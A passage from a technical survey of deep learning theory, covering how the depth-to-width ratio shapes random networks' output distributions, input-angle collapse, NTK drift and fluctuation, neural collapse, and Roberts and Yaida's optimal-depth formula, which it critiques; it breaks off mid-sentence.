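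*Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks* (Hanin and Nica, 2018) proves a general version of this result. It studies the squared length of a fixed vector after multiplication by a product of random matrices in which each neuron is switched on with probability $p$. Setting $p = 1$ gives a linear network, and $p = 1/2$ gives the matrix of derivatives of a ReLU network's output with respect to its input. The theorem therefore also describes how much gradients vary between random draws.

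The weights need not be Gaussian, but their distribution must be symmetric, have finite moments and give no single value positive probability. Its fourth moment matters only through the first layer, where the effect is of order $1/n$. If the layers have different widths, the sum of $1/n_\ell$ over the layers replaces $L/n$, so one layer of 10 neurons contributes as much variance as ten layers of 100. Hanin and Nica bound the error in the distribution by a multiple of $(\sum 1/n_\ell^2)^{1/5}$. For equal widths and a fixed ratio $r = L/n$, this is $(r/n)^{1/5}$, which guarantees convergence but only at a slow rate.

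The limit of $\log S$ depends on the order in which width and depth go to infinity. If the width goes to infinity first, $\log S$ is exactly zero at any depth. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, $\log S$ falls without bound, because each factor lowers it on average. $S$ has a log-normal limit only when depth and width grow together at a fixed ratio.

Given $S$, the output is Gaussian with variance $S$, so in the limit it is a standard Gaussian multiplied by an independent log-normal variable. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, compared this mixture with the outputs of 10,000 random ReLU networks of width 100 at each of several depths from 1 to 50. The outputs became less Gaussian as depth increased but still matched the mixture closely.

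Noci and colleagues proved that all the moments of the output converge to those of the mixture. This did not prove that the distribution itself converges, because other distributions can have all the same moments as a log-normal variable, and they knew of no result ruling this out for the mixture. Even a complete list of cumulants may therefore not identify such a distribution. Celli cites a separate proof that the distribution does converge.

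### The typical network and the average network

The mean of $S$ is 1 at every ratio, but its median is $e^{-5r/2}$ in a ReLU network. As $r$ grows, most networks have a signal well below the average, and a few very large ones keep the average up. The log-normal limit gives the following values, where kurtosis is the fourth moment of the output divided by its squared variance, which is 3 for a Gaussian:

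| $r$ | Variance of $\log S$ | Median of $S$ | Networks with $S$ above its mean | Kurtosis of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 46% | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 36% | 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 21% | 37 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.08 | 13% | 445 |

At $r = 0.5$, the middle 95% of networks have $S$ between about 0.013 and 6.4, a nearly 500-fold range. The critical weight variance sets the average correctly but does not ensure that any particular network starts with a signal of reasonable size.

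High moments are also hard to measure. At $r = 1$ the average of $S^2$ is about 148, and half of it comes from the roughly four networks in a million for which $S$ exceeds 1,800. A simulation of several thousand networks would probably include none of these, so it would greatly underestimate the fourth cumulant. The median of $S$ and the variance of its logarithm are much easier to estimate, and they describe typical networks.

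### The angle between two inputs

A network can only treat two inputs differently if its layers represent them differently. A common measure of this difference is the angle $\theta$ between their activation vectors in a layer. In a ReLU network at initialisation, this angle shrinks with depth until the activation vectors of all inputs point in almost the same direction. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2024) calls this depth degeneracy.

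The angle shrinks even at infinite width. ReLU outputs are never negative, so all activation vectors lie in the same corner of space. The infinite-width rule is

$$\cos\theta_{\ell+1} = \frac{\sin\theta_\ell + (\pi - \theta_\ell)\cos\theta_\ell}{\pi}.$$

One layer brings two inputs at right angles to within 71 degrees of each other. After many layers the angle is about $3\pi/\ell$ radians.

Finite width adds another source of shrinkage. Jakub and Nica derive an approximate rule for small angles:

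$$\log\sin^2\theta_{\ell+1} \approx \log\sin^2\theta_\ell - \frac{2}{3\pi}\theta_\ell - \frac{2}{n}.$$

The middle term on the right gives the infinite-width behaviour and weakens as the angle shrinks, but the last term does not weaken. Over $L$ layers, the last term multiplies the angle by about $e^{-L/n} = e^{-r}$, so the angle eventually falls exponentially with depth rather than as $1/\ell$. For example, in a network of width 256 with an initial angle of 0.1 radians, the infinite-width part of the rule gives an angle of 0.027 after 256 layers, while the full rule gives about 0.014.

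The angle also varies between random draws, whereas in infinite-width theory it has no variance. When the angle is small, each layer adds about $8/n$ to the variance of $\log\sin^2\theta$. At $r = 1$, a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides a very small angle by about four.

Jakub and Nica tested their formulas on 5,000 random networks of width 256, starting from an angle of 0.1. The formulas closely matched the mean and standard deviation of $\log\sin^2\theta$ at each layer. At layers 1 and 30, the predicted and simulated distributions were statistically indistinguishable.

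They then tested whether the angle before training could be used to identify networks that train badly. They trained 45 ReLU architectures ten times each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, three standard sets of small images. Architectures with a smaller predicted final angle tended to have lower test accuracy. The infinite-width formula gives the same angle for every network of a given depth, whatever its width.

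This is reasonable evidence that the angle is useful for screening architectures, but weaker evidence that small angles cause poor results, because depth and width also affect training in other ways. Each run also made only one pass through the data, so a network that learned slowly would have scored badly even if it could have caught up later.

### Shaped activations and the covariance equation

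When a ReLU network grows at a fixed ratio, its depth goes to infinity and the angle between any two inputs goes to zero. To avoid this problem, Li, Nica and Roy (2022), in *The Neural Covariance SDE*, made the activation function closer to linear as the network grows, which gave a more useful limit. Earlier researchers had used this technique, called shaping, to train deep networks quickly without the normalisation layers that usually keep signals at a stable size, but they chose the activation function's shape using infinite-width formulas.

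For activations like ReLU, Li and colleagues use a slope of $1 + c_+/\sqrt{n}$ for positive numbers and $1 + c_-/\sqrt{n}$ for negative ones, where $c_+$ and $c_-$ are constants. With $c_+ = 0$ and $c_- = -1$, the negative slope is 0.9 at width 100 and 0.99 at width 10,000. In each layer, the bend in the activation changes the angle between two inputs by an amount proportional to the square of the difference between the slopes, which is of order $1/n$, so the changes add up to a finite amount over $rn$ layers. All inputs still collapse together if the activation approaches linearity more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while a faster approach gives the same limit as a linear network.

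Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle, also called the correlation between the two signals, and let $t = \ell/n$. In the limit, $\rho$ follows a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes a quantity that changes through a steady drift and continual random shocks:

$$d\rho = \left[h(\rho) - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho(1-\rho^2)\right]dt + (1-\rho^2)\,dB.$$

Here $dB$ is the random shock, a Gaussian with variance $dt$. In terms of the angle $\theta$, whose cosine is $\rho$, the effect of the activation function is

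$$h = \frac{(c_+ - c_-)^2}{2\pi}\,(\sin\theta - \theta\cos\theta).$$

The equation runs from $t = 0$ to $t = r$, so the correlation evolves for a time equal to the depth-to-width ratio. The random term vanishes as $\rho$ approaches 1, so signals that become nearly parallel by chance tend to stay nearly parallel.

Li and colleagues also give an equation, the neural covariance SDE, that jointly describes the sizes and correlations of any number of inputs. Given the final covariance matrix, the outputs are Gaussian. Because a shaped network is nearly linear, the variance of the logarithm of its squared signal size is $2r$, compared with $5r$ for an ordinary ReLU network.

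The theory covers fully connected networks with independent Gaussian weights and no biases, and only at initialisation. A smooth activation function $\varphi$ must satisfy $\varphi(0) = 0$ and $\varphi'(0) = 1$ and have a well-behaved fourth derivative. Shaping replaces it with $s\varphi(x/s)$, where $s$ is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. Signals can then explode at a finite value of $t$ if

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\varphi''(0)^2 + \varphi'''(0) > 0.$$

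Tanh is safe by this test. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, is safe only if its centre lies at least $\log(7/4)$, or about 0.56, to the right of zero. Li and colleagues give the smaller value $\log(5/4)$, but that value does not follow from their condition. In simulations of networks with 100 layers of 100 neurons, signals could grow by many orders of magnitude with unshifted softplus but remained stable with a shift of $\log 2$.

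Li and colleagues tested the correlation equation on 8,192 networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons, using $c_+ = 0$, $c_- = -1$ and an initial correlation of 0.3. The equation closely matched the full distribution of final correlations. The median was about 0.55, but roughly a fifth of the networks had a correlation above 0.9. The infinite-width equation predicts about 0.38 for every network. An appendix to *The Neural Covariance SDE* reports further simulations at $r = 1$, in which the largest gap between the predicted and simulated cumulative distributions shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

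Shaping does not remove the effect of the ratio. All the terms in the equation except $h$ are present even in a linear network, so correlations become extreme at large $r$ no matter how close to linear the activation is. Keeping inputs distinct therefore requires limiting $r$ as well as choosing a suitable activation.

### A different limit for each ratio

Noci and colleagues' results show that the distribution of a large ReLU network's output for one input depends on how fast depth grows relative to width. The output becomes Gaussian if depth grows more slowly than width, and approaches the log-normal mixture for their ratio if the two grow in proportion. If depth grows faster, every even moment beyond the variance goes to infinity. Each positive value of $r$ thus has its own non-Gaussian limit, which the small-ratio expansion approximates when $\nu r$ is small.

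Li, Nica and Roy (2021) found, in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, that log-normal behaviour extends from plain fully connected networks to ReLU networks with connections that skip layers. Their simulations agreed with the log-normal limit much better than with the Gaussian limit. The theory still has large gaps, and Celli notes that little is known about unshaped ReLU networks with more than one input.

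Two networks with the same ratio can also differ in how they change the angle between two inputs. A ReLU network with 10 layers of 100 neurons and one with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons both have $r = 0.1$, and the distribution of signal sizes for one input is nearly the same in both. But by the infinite-width formula, two inputs that start at right angles end up about 29 degrees apart in the smaller network and only about 5 degrees apart in the larger one. Keeping the angles comparable requires changing the activation function as well as fixing the ratio.

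## What the depth-to-width ratio does to training

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is constant only at infinite width. In a finite network, it changes during training (called drift here) and differs between random seeds (fluctuation). In the standard parametrisation, both effects grow with the depth-to-width ratio $r = L/n$. Drift is useful because it allows the network to learn features, but fluctuation makes training unpredictable.

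### Drift: the NTK changes during training

Suppose that a network with one output $f$ takes a step of gradient descent on a single example $x$. Each parameter $\theta_\mu$ moves by $-\eta g\,\partial f/\partial\theta_\mu$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the derivative of the error with respect to the output. This alters the gradients themselves, so the NTK changes too:

$$\Delta\Theta(x,x) \approx -2\eta g \sum_{\mu,\nu}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial\theta_\mu\,\partial\theta_\nu}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_\nu}.$$

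Roberts and Yaida call the double sum the differential of the NTK, or dNTK. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the second derivatives are zero, so the dNTK is zero and the features never change. In a fully connected network the dNTK is of order $1/n$, and at criticality its effect grows in proportion to $L/n$.

Hanin and Nica write the output of a network as a sum over all paths from input to output, which helps explain this growth. In a linear or ReLU network, each path uses one weight per layer, so the second derivative involves weights in two different layers. The dNTK by itself averages to zero because it changes sign with the last layer's weights. The average update depends on the dNTK multiplied by the output, and that product contains four paths.

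The weights have mean zero, so a term survives averaging only if the four paths run together in pairs. The path that contributes the second derivative must run with one partner at the first weight and with a different partner at the second. The pairs can exchange partners only at a neuron where all four paths meet, and the chance of this is about $1/n$ in each layer between the two weights. Two layers that lie $k$ layers apart therefore contribute about $k/n$, and adding this up over all pairs of layers gives

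$$\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{L(L^2-1)}{6} \approx \frac{L^3}{6n}.$$

The NTK is a sum over $L$ layers, so Roberts and Yaida divide each layer's learning rate by $L$ to keep the speed of training the same at every depth. The dNTK contains two learning rates, so this division removes a factor of $L^2$ and leaves $r/6$, which agrees with their solution for a linear network in which only the weights learn. For ReLU the result is $r/3$, because four paths that meet at one neuron need only that neuron to be active (probability 1/2), while two pairs at separate neurons need both to be active (probability 1/4). Tanh-like networks have a different constant but the same dependence on $L/n$.

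Hanin and Nica proved a theorem about the first update in a critical ReLU network trained with squared error on one example. Per unit of learning rate, the average change in the NTK divided by its mean is, up to constant factors,

$$\frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of input components. The formula seems to depend on more than $r$, but the difference comes from conventions. The factor $1/n_0$ applies to an input vector of length 1 and disappears if each component is of order 1. Dividing the learning rate by $L$ removes one power of depth, which leaves $r e^{5r}$.

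To show how a changing NTK amounts to feature learning, Roberts and Yaida use a simpler model with fixed features $\phi_j$ and a small quadratic term:

$$f = \sum_j w_j\phi_j(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\sum_{j,k} w_j w_k\,\psi_{jk}(x).$$

A small change in $w_j$ alters the output as if the model had the feature $\phi_j + \epsilon\sum_k w_k\psi_{jk}$. This feature depends on the weights, and therefore on the training data. After training, the model makes the same predictions, to first order in $\epsilon$, as a linear model whose features are the average of the fixed features and the learned ones. In real networks, third derivatives also contribute at order $1/n$.

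*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) gives some experimental evidence of how the drift affects classification. Before training, the largest entries of the NTK matrix lie on its diagonal, so a correction to one example mostly affects that example. Training seems to create blocks of large entries for pairs of examples in the same class, so a correction to one picture of a cat then affects other pictures of cats more than it did before.

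### Fluctuation: the NTK varies between random seeds

Hanin and Nica also studied the NTK before training. For a critical ReLU network with one output, whose biases start at zero but can learn, its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)] = L\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|x|^2}{n_0}\right).$$

The width does not appear, so the infinite-width theory gives the correct average at any width. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) show in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* that the same is true of other activation functions made of two straight lines that meet at zero. They confirmed this by sampling random networks with ReLU and leaky ReLU. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, the average did depend on width.

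The NTK $\Theta$ of an individual network can still be far from the average. Hanin and Nica proved that $\mathbb{E}[\Theta^2]/\mathbb{E}[\Theta]^2$ lies between two constant multiples of $e^{5L/n}$, so the NTK stays random when depth and width grow together.

The NTK is a sum over $L$ layers, but its random variation does not average out as it often does in a sum, because the layers share most of their randomness. A layer's contribution is the squared size of the signal that reaches it from the input, multiplied by the squared size of the gradient that reaches it from the output. Together, the signal and the gradient pass through the whole network, so every contribution contains random factors from nearly all the layers. If these factors are large, all the contributions are large.

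Hanin and Nica's bounds show how the variation grows but not its exact size. Seleznova and Kutyniok found the exact limit for networks whose depth and width grow at a fixed ratio. If the number of inputs stays fixed, the limit at criticality is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta]^2} \to \frac{e^{5r}}{2r}\left(1 - \frac{1-e^{-4r}}{4r}\right).$$

For small $r$ this is about $1 + 11r/3$. It gives the following values:

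| $r$ | $\mathbb{E}[\Theta^2]/\mathbb{E}[\Theta]^2$ | Standard deviation of the NTK, relative to its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.004 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 240% |
| 1 | 56 | 740% |

The standard deviation equals the mean at $r \approx 0.19$. Seleznova and Kutyniok tested the general version of the formula, which includes the number of inputs, on networks of width 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random draws for each configuration. The simulations agreed closely with the formula.

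Variation in the NTK makes it hard to choose a learning rate. With squared error on one example, each small step multiplies the remaining error by about $1 - \eta\,\Theta(x,x)$, so the error shrinks only if $\eta\,\Theta(x,x)$ is between 0 and 2. Suppose we choose $\eta$ so that this product averages 1 across random initializations. At $r = 0.01$, nearly every initialization trains well. At $r = 0.5$, most have an NTK well below the average and learn slowly, while a few have one so large that training diverges.

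Changing the initial weights does not solve this problem. According to Seleznova and Kutyniok, when the weight variance $C_W$ is above the critical value of 2, the relative variation still grows exponentially with $r$, and the expected relative change in the NTK at the first step goes to infinity as the network grows. Below 2, both go to zero, but the stable NTK is of little use because it barely depends on the input. For a network with 100 layers, as many inputs as neurons per layer, $C_W = 1.8$ and an input of length 1, their formulas for the mean show that the biases contribute about 10 to the NTK and the weights only about 0.003.

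Critical initial weights are still the best choice. Guillen and colleagues show that, at every order in $1/n$, the critical weight variance also prevents the NTK's statistics from growing exponentially with depth. They checked this by measuring seven such statistics in random networks below, at and above criticality. At criticality, powers of $L/n$ remain, and they add up to the exponential dependence on $r$ in the formulas above.

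### Three regimes

Drift and fluctuation have the same source. Roberts and Yaida suggest that some first-order correlations between the outputs and the NTK help the network learn features, while others, including the four-point vertex, mainly reflect differences between seeds. Both kinds of correlation grow as $L/n$, so a deeper or narrower network learns features more readily but is less predictable.

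For small $r$, the drift is proportional to $r$, while the standard deviation between seeds is proportional to $\sqrt{r}$. Halving $r$ therefore halves the drift but reduces the standard deviation by only about 30%. As a network becomes wider at fixed depth, its ability to learn features shrinks faster than the variation between seeds.

Roberts and Yaida's three regimes describe what this means for training:

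- As $r$ approaches zero, the features stay fixed. The trained outputs have a Gaussian distribution over random seeds, and they do not depend on the details of the learning algorithm.
- When $r$ is small but positive, the outputs are nearly Gaussian, the NTK drifts, and the choice of algorithm affects the result.
- When $r$ is large, Roberts and Yaida do not expect networks to be trainable in practice.

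Hanin and Nica conjectured in 2019 that the middle regime would allow "weak feature learning", with networks stable enough to train but flexible enough to adapt to the data. The boundaries between regimes are gradual. The third regime nominally begins when $r$ is much greater than 1, but the NTK already varies by two thirds of its mean at $r = 0.1$. Roberts and Yaida use information theory to estimate the best ratio. The trade-off also depends on using the standard parametrisation, since the mean-field parametrisation allows feature learning even as $r$ goes to zero.

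### The ratio as a measure of complexity

Roberts and Yaida argue that $r$, rather than the parameter count, is the right measure of complexity for large neural networks. Statisticians often count parameters, and expect a model with far more parameters than training examples to fit the noise in its data. But large networks with many more parameters than examples often predict well.

Their argument is based on counting the numbers needed to describe how a trained network's outputs are distributed over random seeds. Let $N$ be the total number of training and test examples. At $r = 0$ the distribution is Gaussian and depends only on the training labels, the kernel and the NTK. The kernel and the NTK are symmetric $N \times N$ tables with $N(N+1)/2$ distinct entries each, so the description needs on the order of $N^2$ numbers, or about a million for 1,000 examples.

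The first correction in $r$ involves quantities such as the four-point vertex, which take four inputs at a time, so the description needs on the order of $N^4$ numbers, or about a trillion for the same data. The second correction raises this to $N^6$, and each further correction raises the exponent by two. The larger $r$ is, the more corrections an accurate description requires. Widening a network at fixed depth therefore adds parameters but makes its behaviour simpler. In Roberts and Yaida's view, this resolves the apparent conflict between the success of very large networks and the principle that simple explanations are better. They suggest that the best networks are close to the simplest case but still deep enough to learn features.

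The argument explains why a network with a huge number of parameters need not behave in a complex way. But $r$ is a very incomplete measure of complexity. The architecture and the inputs determine all the numbers in the count before training begins, so a longer description does not mean more freedom to fit the data. Roberts and Yaida similarly note that the extra functions in their quadratic model may restrict what it learns and so reduce overfitting.

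The ratio $r$ also does not measure a network's size. A network with 8 layers of 256 neurons and one with 80 layers of 2,560 neurons have the same $r$, although the second has about a thousand times as many weights. If the larger network performs better, something other than $r$ must be the reason. Nor does $r$ depend on the data, so it is the same whether the labels follow a simple rule or are random.

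The expansion assumes that the number of data points stays fixed as the width grows. If the data set grows with the network, the first correction may be inadequate even when $r$ is small.

### Depth times samples divided by width

The role of the data is clearest in linear networks, for which Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) found exact formulas in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, using Bayesian inference instead of gradient descent. The random starting weights define a prior, a distribution over functions before the network sees any data. Keeping only the weights that fit $P$ training examples exactly gives the posterior.

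A linear network with one output computes $f(x) = \theta\cdot x$ for some vector $\theta$. If there are fewer training examples than input components, the data determine $\theta$ only in the directions the training inputs span. The random weights make all the remaining directions equally likely, so the data can influence only the length of the part of $\theta$ that lies in them.

The training data provide information about this length in a deep linear network, but not in ordinary linear regression with independent Gaussian weights. In the deep network, all the components of $\theta$ share the same random scale, for the same reason that neurons in a layer share a random variance. So if fitting the labels requires large components in the known directions, the components in the unknown directions are probably large too. The training data therefore affect the network's predictions even for inputs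 unlike any in the training set.

When depth and the number of examples are both large but much smaller than the width, and the prior does not depend on the data, the posterior depends on the architecture and the size of the data set only through

$$\lambda_{\text{post}} = \frac{LP}{n} = rP.$$

Hanin and Zlokapa interpret $rP$ as the ratio of the data's degrees of freedom to the prior's. When $L$ random $n \times n$ matrices are multiplied, all but about $n/L$ directions shrink almost to nothing. This count is a heuristic estimate. It implies that the prior has about $n/L = 1/r$ degrees of freedom, while the data have $P$, so the ratio is $rP$.

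The log-normal limit for linear networks leads to the same quantity. Before training, the logarithm of the squared scale has variance $2r$. An estimate of this logarithm from the $P$ examples has variance of about $2/P$. The ratio of the first variance to the second is $rP$, so the scale is determined mostly by the prior if $rP$ is well below 1 and mostly by the data if it is well above 1. For example, a network with 20 layers of 10,000 neurons has $r = 0.002$, so $rP$ is 0.2 with 100 examples and 2 with 1,000.

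As $rP$ increases, the posterior approaches that of a shallow network whose prior is tuned to the data. Hanin and Zlokapa regard this as the best possible way to extrapolate. They also compare architectures by their evidence, the probability that a model assigns to the training data. When the width is proportional to the number of examples, the evidence is highest at a depth-to-width ratio that depends on the data. Much shallower networks have exponentially lower evidence.

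These results show that two linear networks with the same ratio $r$ can adapt to their data to very different degrees if one has more training examples, which limits what a comparison at fixed $r$ can establish. We cannot determine from exact formulas for linear networks whether gradient descent in nonlinear networks follows the same rule.

### Nonlinear networks with many samples

Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, studied fixed-depth nonlinear networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of samples. The important quantity is then the samples-to-width ratio, $P/n$. Earlier work had covered deep linear networks and nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. A rough extension to deep ReLU networks had worked for about 100 samples and fewer than five layers.

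The $n$ neurons in a layer define a $P \times P$ table of similarities between training examples, which varies between random draws of the weights. Exact calculation is very difficult for deep nonlinear networks, so Baglioni and colleagues approximated this table as a Wishart matrix, the kind of random matrix that would arise if the neurons were independent and Gaussian. Under this approximation, a fully connected network with one output predicts with a modified version of its infinite-width kernel, and the modification depends on at most $L$ numbers.

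They compared the theory with samples from the posterior of finite networks. In one test, networks with 200 neurons per layer learned from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The theory accounted for 99.3% of the variance in the training error and 99.9% of the variance in the test error. Overall, it worked well for up to about ten layers and about a thousand samples, but was less accurate when both numbers were large. $LP/n$ is also large in that case, but this does not prove that it is the controlling quantity. At depths above five, the sampled networks could also stay for a long time in states that were not the most probable.

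Roberts and Yaida's count of $N^4$ quantities applies to one systematic way of describing the full distribution of trained outputs. Much shorter descriptions may be enough for particular purposes. For example, Baglioni and colleagues' approximation uses the infinite-width kernel and a handful of extra numbers, and it often predicts the average errors of a finite network well.

### Neural collapse

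The ratio $L/n$ also appears in a recent theory of neural collapse, a pattern that classification networks approach when training continues after the training error has reached zero. It has four parts:

- NC1: examples of the same class have almost identical features in the last hidden layer.
- NC2: the average features of the classes, measured from their common centre, have equal lengths and lie at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
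- NC3: the output weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- NC4: the network assigns each example to the class with the nearest average.

Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, derived a formula for NC1. They measured it as the variance within classes divided by the variance between classes, so a smaller value means more collapse. Under their assumptions, every layer of a trained deep linear network multiplies this value by the same factor, which is slightly below 1. In a wide network with $C$ classes, the total change from the input to the last hidden layer is

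$$\frac{\mathrm{NC1}_{\text{last}}}{\mathrm{NC1}_{\text{input}}} \to \exp\left[-W_0\left(\mu r e^{Cr}\right)\right] \approx 1 - \mu r,$$

where the approximation holds for small $r$ and $W_0(y)$ is the number $w$ that satisfies $we^w = y$. The constant $\mu$ depends on the data and the prior variance of the weights. With five classes and $\mu = 10$, a network with $r = 1/16$ reduces NC1 to about 60% of its input value, and one with $r = 1/8$ reduces it to about 40%.

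This law is consistent with Hanin and Zlokapa's finding that the number of examples matters as much as the depth, because the constant $\mu$ can depend on the number of examples. Gawade and colleagues' formulas for classes with Gaussian noise imply that $\mu$ grows in proportion to the number of examples when the differences between classes are faint. The first-order effect, $\mu r$, is then proportional to $LP/n$. When the differences are clear or the examples are numerous, $\mu$ levels off and further examples have little effect.

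The law requires strong assumptions, including a linear network, classes of equal size, and little label noise. The input kernel must also be exchangeable, meaning that the similarity of two different examples depends only on whether they belong to the same class. Real samples do not satisfy this exactly. This assumption also makes NC2 and NC3 hold perfectly from the start, so the law can only describe NC1. Finally, the theory describes the most probable features of a Bayesian network, which may differ from those that ordinary gradient descent finds.

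Gawade and colleagues solved the theory's equations numerically for widths from 64 to 512, and the curves nearly coincided when plotted against $L/n$. They also trained linear networks with 16 layers of 256 neurons, using gradient descent with added noise to sample from the posterior. NC1 fell more slowly than predicted in the first few layers and then at about the predicted rate. This supports the constant factor per layer, but they trained linear networks of only one shape, so the results don't show whether trained networks depend only on $L/n$. For nonlinear networks with three hidden layers, a related approximation correctly predicted that NC1, NC2 and NC3 would all decrease with depth, but the trained networks collapsed more strongly in the deeper layers than predicted.

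## Estimating the best depth for a given width

A larger depth-to-width ratio $r = L/n$ helps a network learn features but also makes it vary more between random seeds, as *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) notes. Roberts and Yaida derived a formula for the ratio that balances the two effects. The formula depends only on the activation function and the number of output neurons. It gives plausible depths for networks with few outputs, but its derivation has a serious flaw, and the most direct test of it on trained networks gave mixed results.

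### Mutual information between neurons

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Its definition uses entropy, $H(X) = -\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx$, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

It is zero when $X$ and $Y$ are independent and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Roberts and Yaida consider two separate groups of neurons, of sizes $m_1$ and $m_2$, in the last layer of a critical network with one fixed input. They calculate how much information one group's preactivations carry about the other's, over random draws of the starting weights. At infinite width this information is zero because the neurons are independent. In a finite network, the two groups are dependent because they share the random variance $S$.

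For two neurons with variance 1, this link multiplies their joint density by about $1 + \epsilon$, where

$$\epsilon = \frac{V}{4n}(x^2-1)(y^2-1).$$

When $\epsilon$ is small, the mutual information is half the average of $\epsilon^2$. The average of $(x^2-1)^2$ is 2, and so is that of $(y^2-1)^2$, which gives

$$I \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{V}{4n}\right)^2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{V}{n}\right)^2.$$

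Two groups contain $m_1 m_2$ such pairs, and each pair contributes the same amount. Since $V/(nK^2) \approx \nu r$ at the last layer, the leading term is $m_1 m_2\nu^2r^2/8$.

### The formula for the best ratio

The leading term grows with depth forever, so on its own it would favour the deepest possible network. Roberts and Yaida therefore calculated the next term, which has the opposite sign:

$$I \approx \frac{m_1 m_2\,(\nu r)^2}{8}\left[1 - \left(20 + 3(m_1 + m_2)\right)\frac{\nu r}{6}\right].$$

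The sixth cumulant does not affect the result at this order. The first term in the brackets dominates at small $r$ and the second at larger $r$, so the estimate rises and then falls. Its derivative with respect to $r$ is zero at

$$r = \frac{4}{(20 + 3m_1 + 3m_2)\,\nu}.$$

The peak is highest when the two groups are the two halves of the output layer. If that layer has $n_L$ neurons, then $m_1 = m_2 = n_L/2$ and the best ratio is

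$$r^* = \frac{4}{(20 + 3n_L)\,\nu}.$$

For ten outputs, as in a network that recognises handwritten digits, $r^*$ is 0.016 for ReLU, 0.04 for linear networks and 0.12 for tanh. At a width of 1,000 the formula gives these depths:

| Output neurons $n_L$ | ReLU | Linear | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 layers | 77 layers | 231 layers |
| 10 | 16 | 40 | 120 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 2.0 |

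The best depth for tanh is 7.5 times that for ReLU because $\nu$ is 7.5 times smaller for tanh. The mutual information at the peak is small and the same for every activation function, at 0.0067 nats for ten outputs.

Roberts and Yaida interpret $r^*$ as the boundary between networks that use their depth well and networks too noisy to train. They assume that mutual information between neurons is desirable, by analogy with unsupervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. Some unsupervised methods train a network to maximise the mutual information between two representations of the same input.

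### Why the formula fails for many outputs

A classifier with 1,000 categories has 1,000 outputs. If it is a ReLU network of width 1,000, the formula gives a best depth of about a quarter of a layer. This cannot be the depth at which the network becomes too noisy to train, because adding output neurons doesn't change the earlier layers.

The formula fails here because it uses only two terms of a series. Roberts and Yaida justify stopping at $r^3$ by arguing that $\nu r^*$ is small. But the second term is $(20+3n_L)\nu r/6$ times as large as the first, and this factor also depends on the number of outputs, $n_L$. At $r^*$ the factor is always two thirds, so there is no reason to expect the later terms to be negligible.

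For ReLU and linear networks with many outputs, the log-normal limit gives the sum of the whole series. The average squared preactivation in each half of the output layer is an estimate of $S$. The error in its logarithm has variance $4/n_L$, while $\log S$ itself has variance $\nu r$. The two halves therefore provide two noisy measurements of the same quantity, and their mutual information depends only on $x = n_L\nu r/4$:

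$$I = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{(1+x)^2}{1+2x} = \frac{x^2}{2} - x^3 + \dots$$

The first two terms match those of Roberts and Yaida when $n_L$ is large, and alone they peak at $x = 1/3$. The full expression keeps rising as $r$ increases. For a ReLU network with 10 layers, a width of 1,000 and 1,000 outputs, the full expression gives a mutual information of 0.97 nats. The first two terms alone give about $-1{,}900$ nats, which is impossible because mutual information is never negative.

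With few outputs, the exact curve is more complicated, but it also rises without limit at large $r$. The range of likely values of $S$ keeps widening, while each neuron still gives an equally precise estimate of $S$. The two-term calculation therefore does not establish that a best ratio exists.

The $r^3$ term is also incomplete. Roberts and Yaida substitute $\nu r$ for $V/(nK^2)$, but the exact value for large ReLU and linear networks is $e^{\nu r} - 1$. Including the second-order term of this expression changes the 20 in the formula to 14, which raises $r^*$ from 0.016 to 0.018 for a ReLU network with ten outputs.

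A more basic problem is the choice of mutual information as the quantity to maximise. The calculation covers random draws of the weights for a single input, so it measures how much the size of the signal varies from one network to another, which is the seed noise that makes deep networks hard to train. It does not measure how well the neurons distinguish between inputs, which matters far more for accuracy. Roberts and Yaida also find that any three groups of neurons hold this information redundantly, as one would expect if they all reflect the same number, $S$.

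### Skip connections with an adjustable weight

A skip connection carries a layer's signal past the next layer and adds it back in. Engineers introduced these connections because very deep plain networks had higher training error than shallower ones, even though the extra layers should have made the training data easier to fit. To see whether skip connections raise the best ratio, Roberts and Yaida give them an adjustable weight $\gamma$:

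$$z_i^{(\ell+1)} = b_i^{(\ell+1)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}^{(\ell+1)}\,\sigma\!\left(z_j^{(\ell)}\right) + \gamma\, z_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives an ordinary fully connected network. The skip connection adds $\gamma^2K$ to the next layer's kernel, so the random weights must contribute less if the signal is to keep its size. The critical weight variance is
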